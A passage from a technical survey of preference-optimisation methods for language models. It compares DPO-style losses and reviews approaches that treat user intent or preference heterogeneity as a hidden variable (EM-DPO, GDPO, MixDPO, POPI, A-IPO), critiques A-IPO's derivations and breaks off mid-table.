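| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.0 | −1.8 | – |
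| Li, Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | +2.6 | −11.5 | +4.1 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Li, Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K (strict) | −2.5 | +2.0 | – | – | −3.6 |
| Jin and colleagues, film and TV reviews | −10.3 | – | −1.0 | – | −0.3 |

No loss consistently outperforms DPO. In the two comparisons that tuned each loss separately, the pairwise losses stay within 1.4 points of DPO. Both differences of more than 10 points come from studies that did not tune each loss separately. Unsuitable settings, more than the losses themselves, may therefore have produced the extreme results.

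The studies seem to conflict over pointwise losses. Cal-DPO and KTO scored slightly above DPO in Li's 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that pointwise losses did clearly worse. Model size could explain this, because Gorbatovski and colleagues found little difference on their smallest model, and KTO scored below DPO under both scoring rules in Li's 7-billion-parameter test. However, Li's 7-billion-parameter result comes from a single run of one pointwise loss, and the tasks also differed.

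The two studies also disagree about how much the choice of loss matters. Li puts the effect at about 1 point, while Gorbatovski and colleagues find a 5-point gap between two families. Part of the reason is statistical. Li compared each variant with DPO separately, using noisy scores, whereas the other study averaged four losses in each family, which makes a shared difference easier to detect. Li repeated each run but didn't tune the losses, and Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned them but trained only once at each setting. Repeating the best few settings for each loss with several random seeds would give a much firmer estimate and take a small fraction of the compute used in the original search.

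## Treating the user's intent as a hidden variable (2023–2026)

All the losses compared so far score an answer against the words of the prompt, so none of them helps when people type the same words but want different things. Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain prompt want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, and each always chooses the kind they want. The pooled data then show a 60% preference for the short answer, which DPO with beta at 0.1 fits with a gap of 4.1 between the log-ratios. If the reference model gave both answers the same probability, the trained policy gives the short one 98% of the time. The other 40% of users almost never get the detailed answer they want, and the data contain no information that could be used to identify them.

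### What pooled comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, the rater's instructions or a momentary lapse of judgement. They proved that a score fitted with the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating the other answers, which voting theorists call the Borda count. IPO deliberately uses this average as its reward, while the Bradley–Terry fit produces the same ranking unintentionally. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give any answer any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to DPO's policy.

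With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, which doesn't record how much the outcome matters to each person. Suppose the 60% of people who want a short answer value it at 1 and the detailed one at 0.8, while the others value the short answer at 0 and the detailed one at 1. The detailed answer is worth 0.88 on average and the short one 0.60, yet the short one wins the vote. If the first group valued the detailed answer at only 0.2, its average would drop to 0.52 and the short answer would be better. Everyone makes the same choices in both cases, so no method that uses only the choices can distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context.

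Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Training on their votes removes the information, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

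Hidden context can be harmless if it adds independent random noise with the same distribution to every answer's value, because the fitted order then generally matches the order of average values. The Borda count has a second weakness, which is that raters can gain by lying. Someone who likes A best, B second and C least can claim to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average and helps A.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In the simpler version, the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the loss for a pair is

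$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_w) - \mu(y_l)}{\sqrt{s(y_w)^2 + s(y_l)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested it on Anthropic's dialogues, where raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness pairs alone and 77% for the harmlessness pairs, but only 53% when it trained on both without being told which was which.

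The spread of scores also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on all the pairs preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreak prompts. A second distributional version did so for 32% when it compared average scores, but for only 13% when it compared the bottom 1% of each answer's distribution, because answers that pleased one set of raters and alarmed the other had very low scores there. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

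### Utility that depends on intent

A wide distribution reveals that people disagree about an answer, but not which of them is asking. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, made the missing information an explicit variable. In their formalism, a user has an intent $i$ and then picks a prompt $x$ that expresses only part of it. Preferences depend on the intent:

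$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid i) = \sigma\big(u(i, y_1) - u(i, y_2)\big)$$

An annotator who sees only the prompt has to guess the intent from the distribution $p(i \mid x)$. Pitis and colleagues define an answer's value for the prompt as its average over that distribution, $u(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[u(i,y)]$. Pooled comparisons can't reliably recover this average.

Extra context $z$, such as a sentence about what the answer is for, narrows down the intent. Let $\Delta$ be the true margin between two answers for the prompt, $\Delta_z$ the margin once the context is known, and hats mark the model's estimates. Then

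$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| \;+\; \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z \mid x) - \hat p(z \mid x)|$$

The first sum is the error in judging answers when the context is known, and the second is the error in guessing the context. In the running example, suppose the margin in favour of the short answer is +2 for people who want one and −2 for the rest. The true average is 0.4. A model that has both margins exactly right but assigns the two groups equal probability estimates 0, and the whole error of 0.4 falls in the second sum of the bound. Better preference labels wouldn't fix that error because the margins are already correct, so the model needs better information about intent.

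Splitting the problem this way is useful only if models use the context. To test and train that ability, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples, each with one prompt, two answers, and two contexts that favour different answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In one context a student is writing it for a nutrition class, and in the other for a business competition. Without the context, a model can do no better than chance at picking the preferred answer. Human checkers agreed with at least 95% of the labels in a small sample.

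| Judge | No context | One-sentence criterion | Description of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, trained on the new data | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The training data included similar examples, so the trained model's scores are inflated. The model scored 78.7% on another group's context-dependent data, up from 67.9% before training. Models could also ignore context that conflicted with their usual judgement. When the context called for deliberately bad answers, GPT-4 Turbo still matched 39% of the original human choices from Chatbot Arena, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model matched 72%.

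Guessing the context was much harder than using it. For 1,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4 wrote a plausible context from the prompt and the two answers. Adding this context raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4's input also included the user's choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but the context it wrote could then reveal that choice.

### One request, one person, one group

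The hidden variable can mean very different things, and methods that suit one can fail on another:

| | Intent in one request | A person's lasting tastes | Group opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Wanting detail today because of an exam | Usually liking short answers | 40% of a country's adults supporting a policy |
| Evidence that would reveal it | The conversation, or the user's reply to a question | The same person's earlier choices | A survey |
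| Aim | The answer this user needs now | A suitable style across many requests | A fair spread of views |

In another experiment, Pitis and colleagues studied lasting tastes by inventing five user profiles and having GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. Their trained model predicted 52.8% of these choices without a profile and 80.3% with one. When GPT-4 had to infer the profile from examples of the user's choices, accuracy was 63.7% with two examples and 76.2% with 32. One profile can therefore help with many prompts, though a real person's tastes may be less consistent than GPT-4's imitation of an invented user.

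Group membership is a weaker guide to individuals. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. But agreement on toxicity within each group was low (a reliability coefficient of 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement), so knowing a user's gender and politics would still leave most of that user's preferences uncertain.

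Confusing group opinion with intent can make a model less useful. In the running example, 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one. If the model matched that split by giving short answers to a random 60% of users and detailed answers to the rest, only 52% would get what they wanted. Always giving the short answer would satisfy 60%. Matching the split makes sense when the aim is to represent a range of opinions, but not when each user wants one particular thing.

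### EM-DPO: sorting users into hidden types

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each user belongs to one of $K$ types with different lasting preferences. Nobody labels the types. Their method, EM-DPO, trains one policy per type and uses expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that user $i$ belongs to type $k$:

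$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of users of type $k$, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that type $k$'s policy gives to user $i$'s $j$-th recorded choice under DPO's preference formula. The second step updates the shares and trains every policy with DPO on all the data, weighting each user's pairs by $\gamma_{i,k}$.

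Suppose there are two equally common types, and a user has made three choices. If the first type's policy gives each choice a probability of 0.7 and the second's gives each 0.4, the products are 0.343 and 0.064, so the probability that the user belongs to the first type is 84%. After only one choice, it would be 64%.

A developer who can't tell which type a new user belongs to needs a single policy. The second algorithm, MinMax-DPO, looks for the policy that disappoints no type too badly:

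$$\min_{\pi} \max_{w} \sum_k w_k \Big([R_k(\pi)]^{+} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big), \qquad R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

The regret $R_k$ is the average reward that type $k$ loses by getting this policy instead of its own, $\pi_k$. The superscript plus sign replaces negative regrets with zero. The weights $w_k$ sum to 1, so maximising over them puts all the weight on the type with the largest regret. In practice, Chidambaram and colleagues alternate between a few batches of weighted DPO and an update that increases the weight of types with high regret.

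They tested EM-DPO and MinMax-DPO on simulated users who each answered 32 survey questions according to opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. EM-DPO predicted choices slightly better than ordinary DPO for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), and slightly worse for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). The comparison gives EM-DPO an advantage, because it uses whichever of EM-DPO's policies best suits each country. MinMax-DPO did better, cutting the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. Regret is calculated using the policies EM-DPO learned, so the measure is only as good as the sorting of users into types.

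### Why three-way choices reveal more than two-way ones

However many users there are, sorting them can fail if each makes only one two-way choice. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for rewards of the form $r(x,y) = v \cdot \psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists known features of an answer, such as its length and formality, and $v$ holds one person's weights on them. Suppose half of the users have weights $v$ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, $-v$. If the reward difference between two answers is $d$ for the first half, the share of all users who choose the first answer is

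$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(-d) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Every comparison comes out even. The same would happen if the two halves disagreed twice as strongly, or if everyone were indifferent.

Choosing the best of three answers removes the ambiguity. Take a brief, a medium and a detailed answer, with scores of −2, 0 and 2 for half of the users and 2, 0 and −2 for the other half:

| Population | Brief | Medium | Detailed | Any two of them |
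|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 44% | 12% | 44% | 50–50 |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50–50 |

Few people in the divided population pick the middle answer, so the three-way choices expose the division. A theorem from econometrics, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to language models, guarantees that one such choice per user is enough to recover the whole distribution of $v$, given unlimited users. Besides a linear reward and logistic choices, it needs four conditions:

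1. Users choose from at least three answers.
2. Extreme weights are rare enough that the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments determine it completely.
3. The answers' features vary freely in every direction around zero.
4. The answers a user sees don't depend on that user's preferences.

The fourth condition fails if the answers come from a chatbot that already adapts to its users. The third is hard to check for text, and nobody knows the full list of features that matter to people.

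Two-way choices can also work if each user makes many varied ones. With the reward above, a person's weights can be calculated from their choice probabilities on suitably different pairs, provided there are at least as many pairs as features. A realistic reward model could need thousands of comparisons per person. The impossibility result concerns a single two-way choice per user, so it doesn't rule out EM-DPO's use of 32 in the survey experiment.

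To test the theory, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user make one choice. For the opposed pair, EM-DPO's accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% with two-way choices and 58.4% for both with three-way choices. Policies trained with the true personality labels and plenty of data reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so even with three-way choices EM-DPO missed most of the difference between the personalities. The improvement from three-way choices may not come entirely from resolving the ambiguity, because a three-way choice also carries more information in general.

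There are other ways to resolve it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split of anonymous votes could come from people choosing at random, from two firmly opposed camps, or from people who have no preference but must pick something. Asking the same person twice separates out firm disagreement. If $\tau$ measures how much people's average leanings vary, then

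$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with their earlier choice}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

In the running example, two users disagree 48% of the time and nobody changes their mind, so $\tau$ is 0.96. If everyone chose the short answer at random 60% of the time, both probabilities would be 48% and $\tau$ would be zero. Letting people abstain measures how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues argue that developers need both kinds of data to decide whether to average the disagreement away, personalise the model or ask for more information. They tested the method only on synthetic data, and the method assumes that people don't repeat their first answer from memory.

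### GDPO: a belief first, then an answer

Group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO) is designed for group opinion. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, split the policy into two steps, first choosing a belief $b$, such as "strongly agree", and then writing an answer that expresses it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, b)$$

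The loss has one part for each step. The first trains the model to give each belief a probability that matches its share in the group, using a KL divergence and an SFT term on the belief's text. The second is DPO with the belief added to the prompt, so an answer in favour of a policy is compared with other answers given the belief that the policy is good. Training on two people with opposite opinions therefore no longer pushes the same probability in opposite directions.

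Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on conversations based on opinion surveys from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. Under ordinary DPO, the margin for majority opinions grew, while the margin for the least common opinions started negative and became more so. DPO also moved the model's mix of opinions further from that in the surveys, whereas GDPO brought it steadily closer. In a second test, on film reviews, the model chose a star rating and then wrote a review to justify it.

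GDPO doesn't need to infer the opinions, because the training data label each answer with a belief and supply the target shares. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF (2025)* notes that such methods generally need to identify groups explicitly, and instead infers the population's mix from the comparisons. This inference needs extra assumptions, as the example of an even split between two opposed halves shows.

### MixDPO: how strongly people prefer

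Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model a narrower difference between people. They treat beta as a measure of how sharply a person distinguishes between two answers, and replace DPO's fixed value with a distribution learned during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l))\big)\Big]$$

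At a log-ratio gap of 20, a fixed beta of 0.1 predicts that 88% of people will choose the first answer. If half of them have a beta of 0.02 and half 0.18, the prediction is 79%, although the average beta is the same. Variation in beta can therefore explain weak agreement without the assumption that the answers are almost equally good.

The table gives win rates over the SFT model for Pythia-2.8B, with two families of distribution for beta. PRISM and Community Alignment contain choices from deliberately varied groups of people:

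| Dataset | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

On PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B gained only about 3 points with either version. The gamma version also did much worse than DPO on Anthropic's dialogues with both models. Imai and colleagues kept DPO's beta at 0.1, while MixDPO could adjust both the average and the spread of its beta. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better average beta.

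MixDPO can't represent the users in the running example. Beta is always positive, so all users in the model prefer the same answer and differ only in how reliably they choose it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that MixDPO models the strength of preferences and not their direction.

### POPI: a written summary of the user

In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) represent a person's lasting tastes in ordinary language. One model reads a user's past choices or profile, $s$, and writes a summary, $z$. A second model answers prompts with the summary in view. Both train on the same loss:

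$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is DPO with the summary added to the policy's input but not to the reference model's. In the first stage, GRPO trains the summariser while the answering model stays fixed, and the reward is higher when the summary lowers the loss. A summary therefore scores well if adding it to the prompt helps predict which answer this user will choose. An optional second stage trains the answering model.

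Chen and colleagues used simulated users and 3-billion-parameter Llama models. GPT-4o, which could see each user's true description, compared the answers with those of the unpersonalised model. These are the win rates before any training of the answering model:

| Information in the prompt | Explanations for different education levels | Reviews | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's raw data | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
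| An untrained model's summary | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| POPI's summary | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |

For the explanations, POPI's summaries averaged 53 tokens, compared with 3,175 for the raw data. Shortening the untrained model's summaries to 79 tokens left their win rate at 47.5%, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. The second stage raised the role-play win rate to 70.1% but barely changed the result for the explanations.

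Because the summaries are plain text, other models can use them without further training. Across eight such models, POPI's summaries won 70.8% of comparisons on explanations, against 63.1% for the raw data. On role-play, they won only 52.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the role-play data, in which a user's eight recorded choices had little to do with the next prompt.

POPI assumes that a user's preferences are stable. A variant that rewrites the summary for every prompt raised the average on explanations only to 72.1%, but those simulated users had a fixed education level, so rewriting the summary could add little. A summary that says someone likes short answers will steer the model wrong when that person needs detail. Handling such a request requires inferring intent from the prompt itself, as in *A-IPO (2025)*, or asking the user.

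### Who decides between conflicting wishes

When one policy has to serve everyone, somebody must choose a rule for settling conflicts. The rules disagree even on the running example, where the majority values the detailed answer at either 0.8 or 0.2:

| Rule | Majority values detail at 0.8 | Majority values detail at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count (standard training) | Short | Short |
| Highest average value | Detailed | Short |
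| Smallest worst-case regret | Detailed | Detailed |

The last two rules require a common scale for how much each answer is worth to different people. EM-DPO's rewards have a scale, but it comes from how consistently people choose, so a group of hesitant users appears to care less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that favouring people with strong preferences could mean catering to those with the most extreme views.

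Developers also apply rules earlier, when they combine several ratings of one answer. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. The difference may be partly due to the amount of data, because each answer had about three ratings and a majority vote reduces them to one.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make the rule explicit for a different decision, which people to ask. They consider a developer who uses a language model to predict most people's choices from their profiles and can afford to collect only some real ones. The predictions are better for some people than for others. If $U_i$ is 1 minus the average squared error in person $i$'s labels, the developer chooses which labels to collect by maximising

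$$J = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The weight $w_i$ is higher for members of a group the developer has decided to favour. The exponent $\rho$ controls how much priority goes to people the labels represent badly, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With $\rho$ at 1, only the weighted average matters. In the main experiment, $\rho$ was −5 and $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, so a small improvement for someone at 0.6 counted 4.2 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. Members of the favoured group had only double weight, so a badly represented outsider would still take priority over a well-represented member.

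Ding and colleagues prove that maximising the plain average can leave a group's minimum requirement unmet even when the budget could satisfy everyone's, and that suitable weights can fix this. They also prove that if $\rho$ is negative enough, the best allocation is the one that most helps the worst-represented person, whatever the weights, so the favoured group loses its priority.

In experiments with synthetic personas, collecting 20% of the labels this way and then training with DPO closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between using only predicted labels and using only true ones. The favoured group was a random tenth of the personas, so the experiment didn't involve a real dispute over whose needs should come first. The weights affect only how accurately the data record each person's wishes. Every comparison comes with a profile, so the policy can learn a different answer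 for each person, but the method doesn't settle what to do when two people must share an answer.

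## Adaptive Intent-driven Preference Optimization (2025)

GDPO needs training data that state the belief behind each answer. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that many real preference datasets lack such statements, and suggested treating beliefs as latent variables. Adaptive intent-driven preference optimisation (A-IPO), which Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, applies a similar idea to single requests. It predicts an intent from each prompt, gives the policy both, and adds a bonus to the loss for answers that match the intent. A-IPO keeps DPO's logistic loss and sets no target for the gap between log-ratios, so despite its name it isn't a version of identity preference optimisation (IPO).

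### From a prompt to an intent

A-IPO prepares each prompt in several steps. Wang and colleagues illustrate the first two with the question "Which drink caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease?"

1. A language model picks out the key elements, which here are the drink, the name and the disease.
2. For each element, it lists eight to ten possible meanings or associations. The drink could be beer, wine or a soft drink, and the name suggests "Muslim", "Asian" and "male", among others.
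3. It removes irrelevant or extreme candidates and marks guesses about identity as uncertain.
4. It writes three to five short reasoning steps and a main intent.
5. A search adds related text from Wikipedia, and a fact-checking model keeps only the sentences it can verify.
6. A classifier reads the prompt and the remaining text, then predicts the intent.

In the main description, the early steps split the prompt into sub-questions, but the detailed instructions specify neutral statements. Statements make more sense because a fact-checker can't verify a question.

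Guessing someone's religion from their name is risky, and Wang and colleagues warn that wrong guesses could amplify stereotypes. The instructions forbid the model to assert a person's religion or behaviour based only on a name or region.

The classifier is BERT-base, a small model that reads text but doesn't write it. Let $s_k$ be 1 if intent $k$ is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $i_k$ be the predicted probability of that intent. With $K$ possible intents, the classifier's loss is

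$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s_k \log i_k + (1-s_k)\log(1-i_k)\big]$$

Suppose a user wants a short answer, and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.7 to that intent and 0.2 to wanting a detailed answer. The loss is then 0.290. This formula allows several intents to apply at once, although the classifier was limited to one in the experiments. A table of learned vectors turns the classifier's probabilities into a single vector that represents the intent.

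The training data includes labels for the correct values of $s_k$, so the intent is hidden only when the trained model is given a new prompt. EM-DPO, by contrast, has to infer its user types without labels.

The classifier also has no information about the user beyond the prompt. If two people type the same words but one wants a short answer and the other a detailed one, it makes the same prediction for both. EM-DPO, by contrast, can use each person's earlier choices. A-IPO can help when the prompt contains a clue that the policy would otherwise overlook, such as a mention of an exam. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work well on very ambiguous prompts.

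### The full objective

Wang and colleagues add a similarity bonus to DPO's implicit reward. For an intent $I$, the reward is

$$r'(x,y,I) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x,I)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,I)} + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,I) + \beta \log Z(x,I)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}(y,I)$ measures how well the answer matches the intent. As in DPO, the last term cancels when the loss compares two answers. Writing $h_I$ for the gap between the two log-ratios given the intent, and $\Delta\mathrm{sim}$ for the chosen answer's similarity minus the rejected answer's, the full loss is

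$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{A-IPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_{I \sim q(I \mid x)} \log \sigma(\beta h_I)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mathrm{sim}] \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(I \mid x)\,\|\,p(I))\big]$$

The first term is DPO's loss, averaged over the intents that the classifier considers possible. The second lowers the loss when the chosen answer matches the intent better than the rejected answer does. The third keeps the classifier's prediction $q(I \mid x)$ close to a prior distribution $p(I)$, which is the same for every prompt.

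The third term hardly matters in practice, because Wang and colleagues tried only 0 and 0.01 for $\gamma$. One of their benchmarks has 231 intents. If the prior were uniform over them and the classifier were certain of one, the KL divergence would be 5.44, and the term would add at most 0.054 to the loss.

First, SFT on the chosen answers produces the reference model, and the classifier is trained separately. The policy and the classifier are then trained together.

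### Where the similarity bonus goes

The loss above puts the similarity bonus outside the logistic function, but the theorems about A-IPO put it inside, as $-\log \sigma(\beta h_I + \lambda\Delta\mathrm{sim})$. The two versions train the policy differently. For the worked pair from the DPO derivation, with a margin of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.5, the results are:

| Version | Loss | Weight in the policy's gradient |
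|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| Bonus inside the logistic function | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| Bonus outside it | 0.054 | 0.426 |

Putting the bonus outside lowers the loss but doesn't change the policy's gradient, because the two answers come from a fixed dataset and their similarity to a given intent doesn't depend on the policy. The bonus could still affect the policy indirectly by training the classifier to predict intents that resemble the chosen answers, which would change the policy's input.

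With the bonus inside, the policy gets a weaker push towards the chosen answer. This version has the same form as R-DPO's loss, with similarity in place of length. Just as R-DPO's policy learns less of people's preference for long answers, A-IPO's learns less of their preference for answers that match the intent:

$$\pi(y \mid x,I) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x,I)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,I))/\beta}$$

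This formula comes from Wang and colleagues' proof, and the minus sign is the opposite of what they want. Suppose 69% of people prefer the chosen answer, which corresponds to a margin of 0.8. DPO with beta at 0.1 would fit this with a log-ratio gap of 8. If the bonus supplies 0.5 of the margin, the policy needs a gap of only 3. The trained model doesn't use the bonus when it writes an answer, so it favours the matching answer less than a DPO model would. To strengthen the preference, the loss would have to subtract the bonus. The worked pair's margin would then be −0.2 and its weight would rise to 0.550.

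The effect was probably small in the experiments, where $\lambda$ was at most 0.5. If the two answers differ in similarity by 0.2, the bonus is at most 0.1, and the weight falls only from 0.426 to 0.401.

The bonus moves outside the logistic function during the derivation in the paper's appendix. Wang and colleagues start with it inside, then substitute the policy into the formula and leave the bonus out of the brackets. For the worked pair, the resulting formula gives a preference probability of 0.574 + 0.5, or 107%. They then state a lower bound on $\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that people prefer the chosen answer:

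$$\log P \;\ge\; \lambda\Delta\mathrm{sim} + \mathbb{E}_{I}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h_I)\big]$$

If only one intent is possible, the left side for the worked pair is $\log\sigma(0.8)$, or −0.371, and the right side is −0.054, so the inequality is false. Because $\log\sigma$ never rises faster than its input, $\log\sigma(a+b)$ is at most $\log\sigma(a)+b$ for any positive bonus $b$. With one intent, the left side is therefore at most the right side, which is the reverse of the claimed bound. The appendix also subtracts the KL term from the right side, but that term is zero with one intent. Keeping the bonus inside $\log\sigma$ and subtracting the KL term would give a valid bound, but the bonus would then weaken training as described above.

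### What the theorems establish

By the first theorem, any reward can be written as beta times a log-ratio, plus the similarity term, plus a constant for each prompt and intent. This would also hold if the similarity scores were random numbers, because the policy can adjust to cancel them, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the similarity term to help.

The second is that the best possible predictor of people's choices can't get worse when it receives the intent as well as the prompt. This is also true, since the predictor can ignore the intent. But the claim assumes that the model finds the best predictor, and a real model may not, because its data is limited and some of the predicted intents are wrong.

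A third result is that a positive bonus raises the predicted probability of the recorded choice and lowers the loss, because it adds to the margin. This holds even if the policy's answers don't change. Wang and colleagues extend the result to a whole dataset, claiming that the average loss can't rise with $\lambda$ if the average similarity difference is at least zero. A dataset of two pairs disproves this. If one pair has a margin of 3 and a similarity difference of 0.5, and the other has a margin of −3 and a difference of −0.4, the average difference is positive, but raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 raises the average loss from 1.55 to 1.73. The claim does hold if no pair has a negative difference.

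Wang and colleagues also argue that A-IPO protects against very poor results on the hardest prompts. However, their formula minimizes the loss over intents for each prompt, subject to a KL penalty. This selects the easiest reading of a prompt instead of the hardest, so it doesn't limit the worst-case loss.

The last part of the theory connects the classifier's loss to variational inference, a standard way of fitting models with hidden variables. Wang and colleagues say that their loss is an approximation and can be lower than the true one. For example, if half of the possible hidden values give the correct label a probability of 99% and the other half give it 1%, the average probability is 50% and the approximate loss is 0.69, but the true average loss is 2.31.

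None of this shows that A-IPO fails in practice. A small model might well make better use of the clues in a prompt if it is first given the intent they suggest, but experiments would need to test this.

### How the benchmarks define intent

Wang and colleagues built two benchmarks and adapted a third:

| | Real-pref | Attack-pref | GlobalOpinionQA-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 7,303 | 6,758 | 4,960 |
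| Prompts | Everyday scenarios that contain cultural clues | Factual questions combined with an irrelevant one | Survey questions |
| Preferred answer | Respects the intent | Answers the main question | Expresses the most popular opinion |
| Rejected answer | Ignores or contradicts the intent | Is a corrupted version | Expresses another opinion, chosen at random |

Each Real-pref example began with one of 231 intents from areas such as food, religion and music. GPT-4 wrote a question containing clues to that intent, along with both answers. Human annotators checked the results, but the preferences don't come from real users choosing between answers. The questions are also unusually easy to interpret, because GPT-4 was told to include the clues. The classifier identified the intent correctly 92.2% of the time, with only about 25 training examples per intent. Accuracy ranged from 90.2% for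 religion to 94.0% for music.

Many of these intents, such as following a religious diet, are closer to lasting preferences than to what someone wants from one request. Wang and colleagues present the results as evidence that A-IPO serves minorities better, but they support this with averages over the whole benchmark instead of separate scores for common and rare preferences.

Attack-pref tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant questions. These questions are whimsical, such as whether elephants fly, and the instructions for writing them exclude harmful content. A high score is therefore weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks or malicious instructions.

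GlobalOpinionQA-Ext uses the American part of a survey dataset and treats each answer option as an intent. The most popular option is always the preferred one, so the benchmark rewards the bias towards majorities that A-IPO is supposed to correct. For GDPO, Yao and colleagues used the same survey source but chose preferred answers in proportion to the population's opinions. On one of their questions, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of people said it was doing a "somewhat good job" and 8% a "very bad job". A model that reproduced those shares exactly would succeed at GDPO's task, but under GlobalOpinionQA-Ext's rule, 44% of its answers to this question would be wrong.

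### Results on two small models

Wang and colleagues trained the same two models as Yao and colleagues, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. Win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 prefers to the benchmark's own preferred answer. Intent match is the share that GPT-4 judges to express the labelled intent, and defence rate is the share that answer the main question and ignore the distraction. All figures are percentages.

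| GPT-2 Large | Untrained | SFT | DPO | GDPO | A-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
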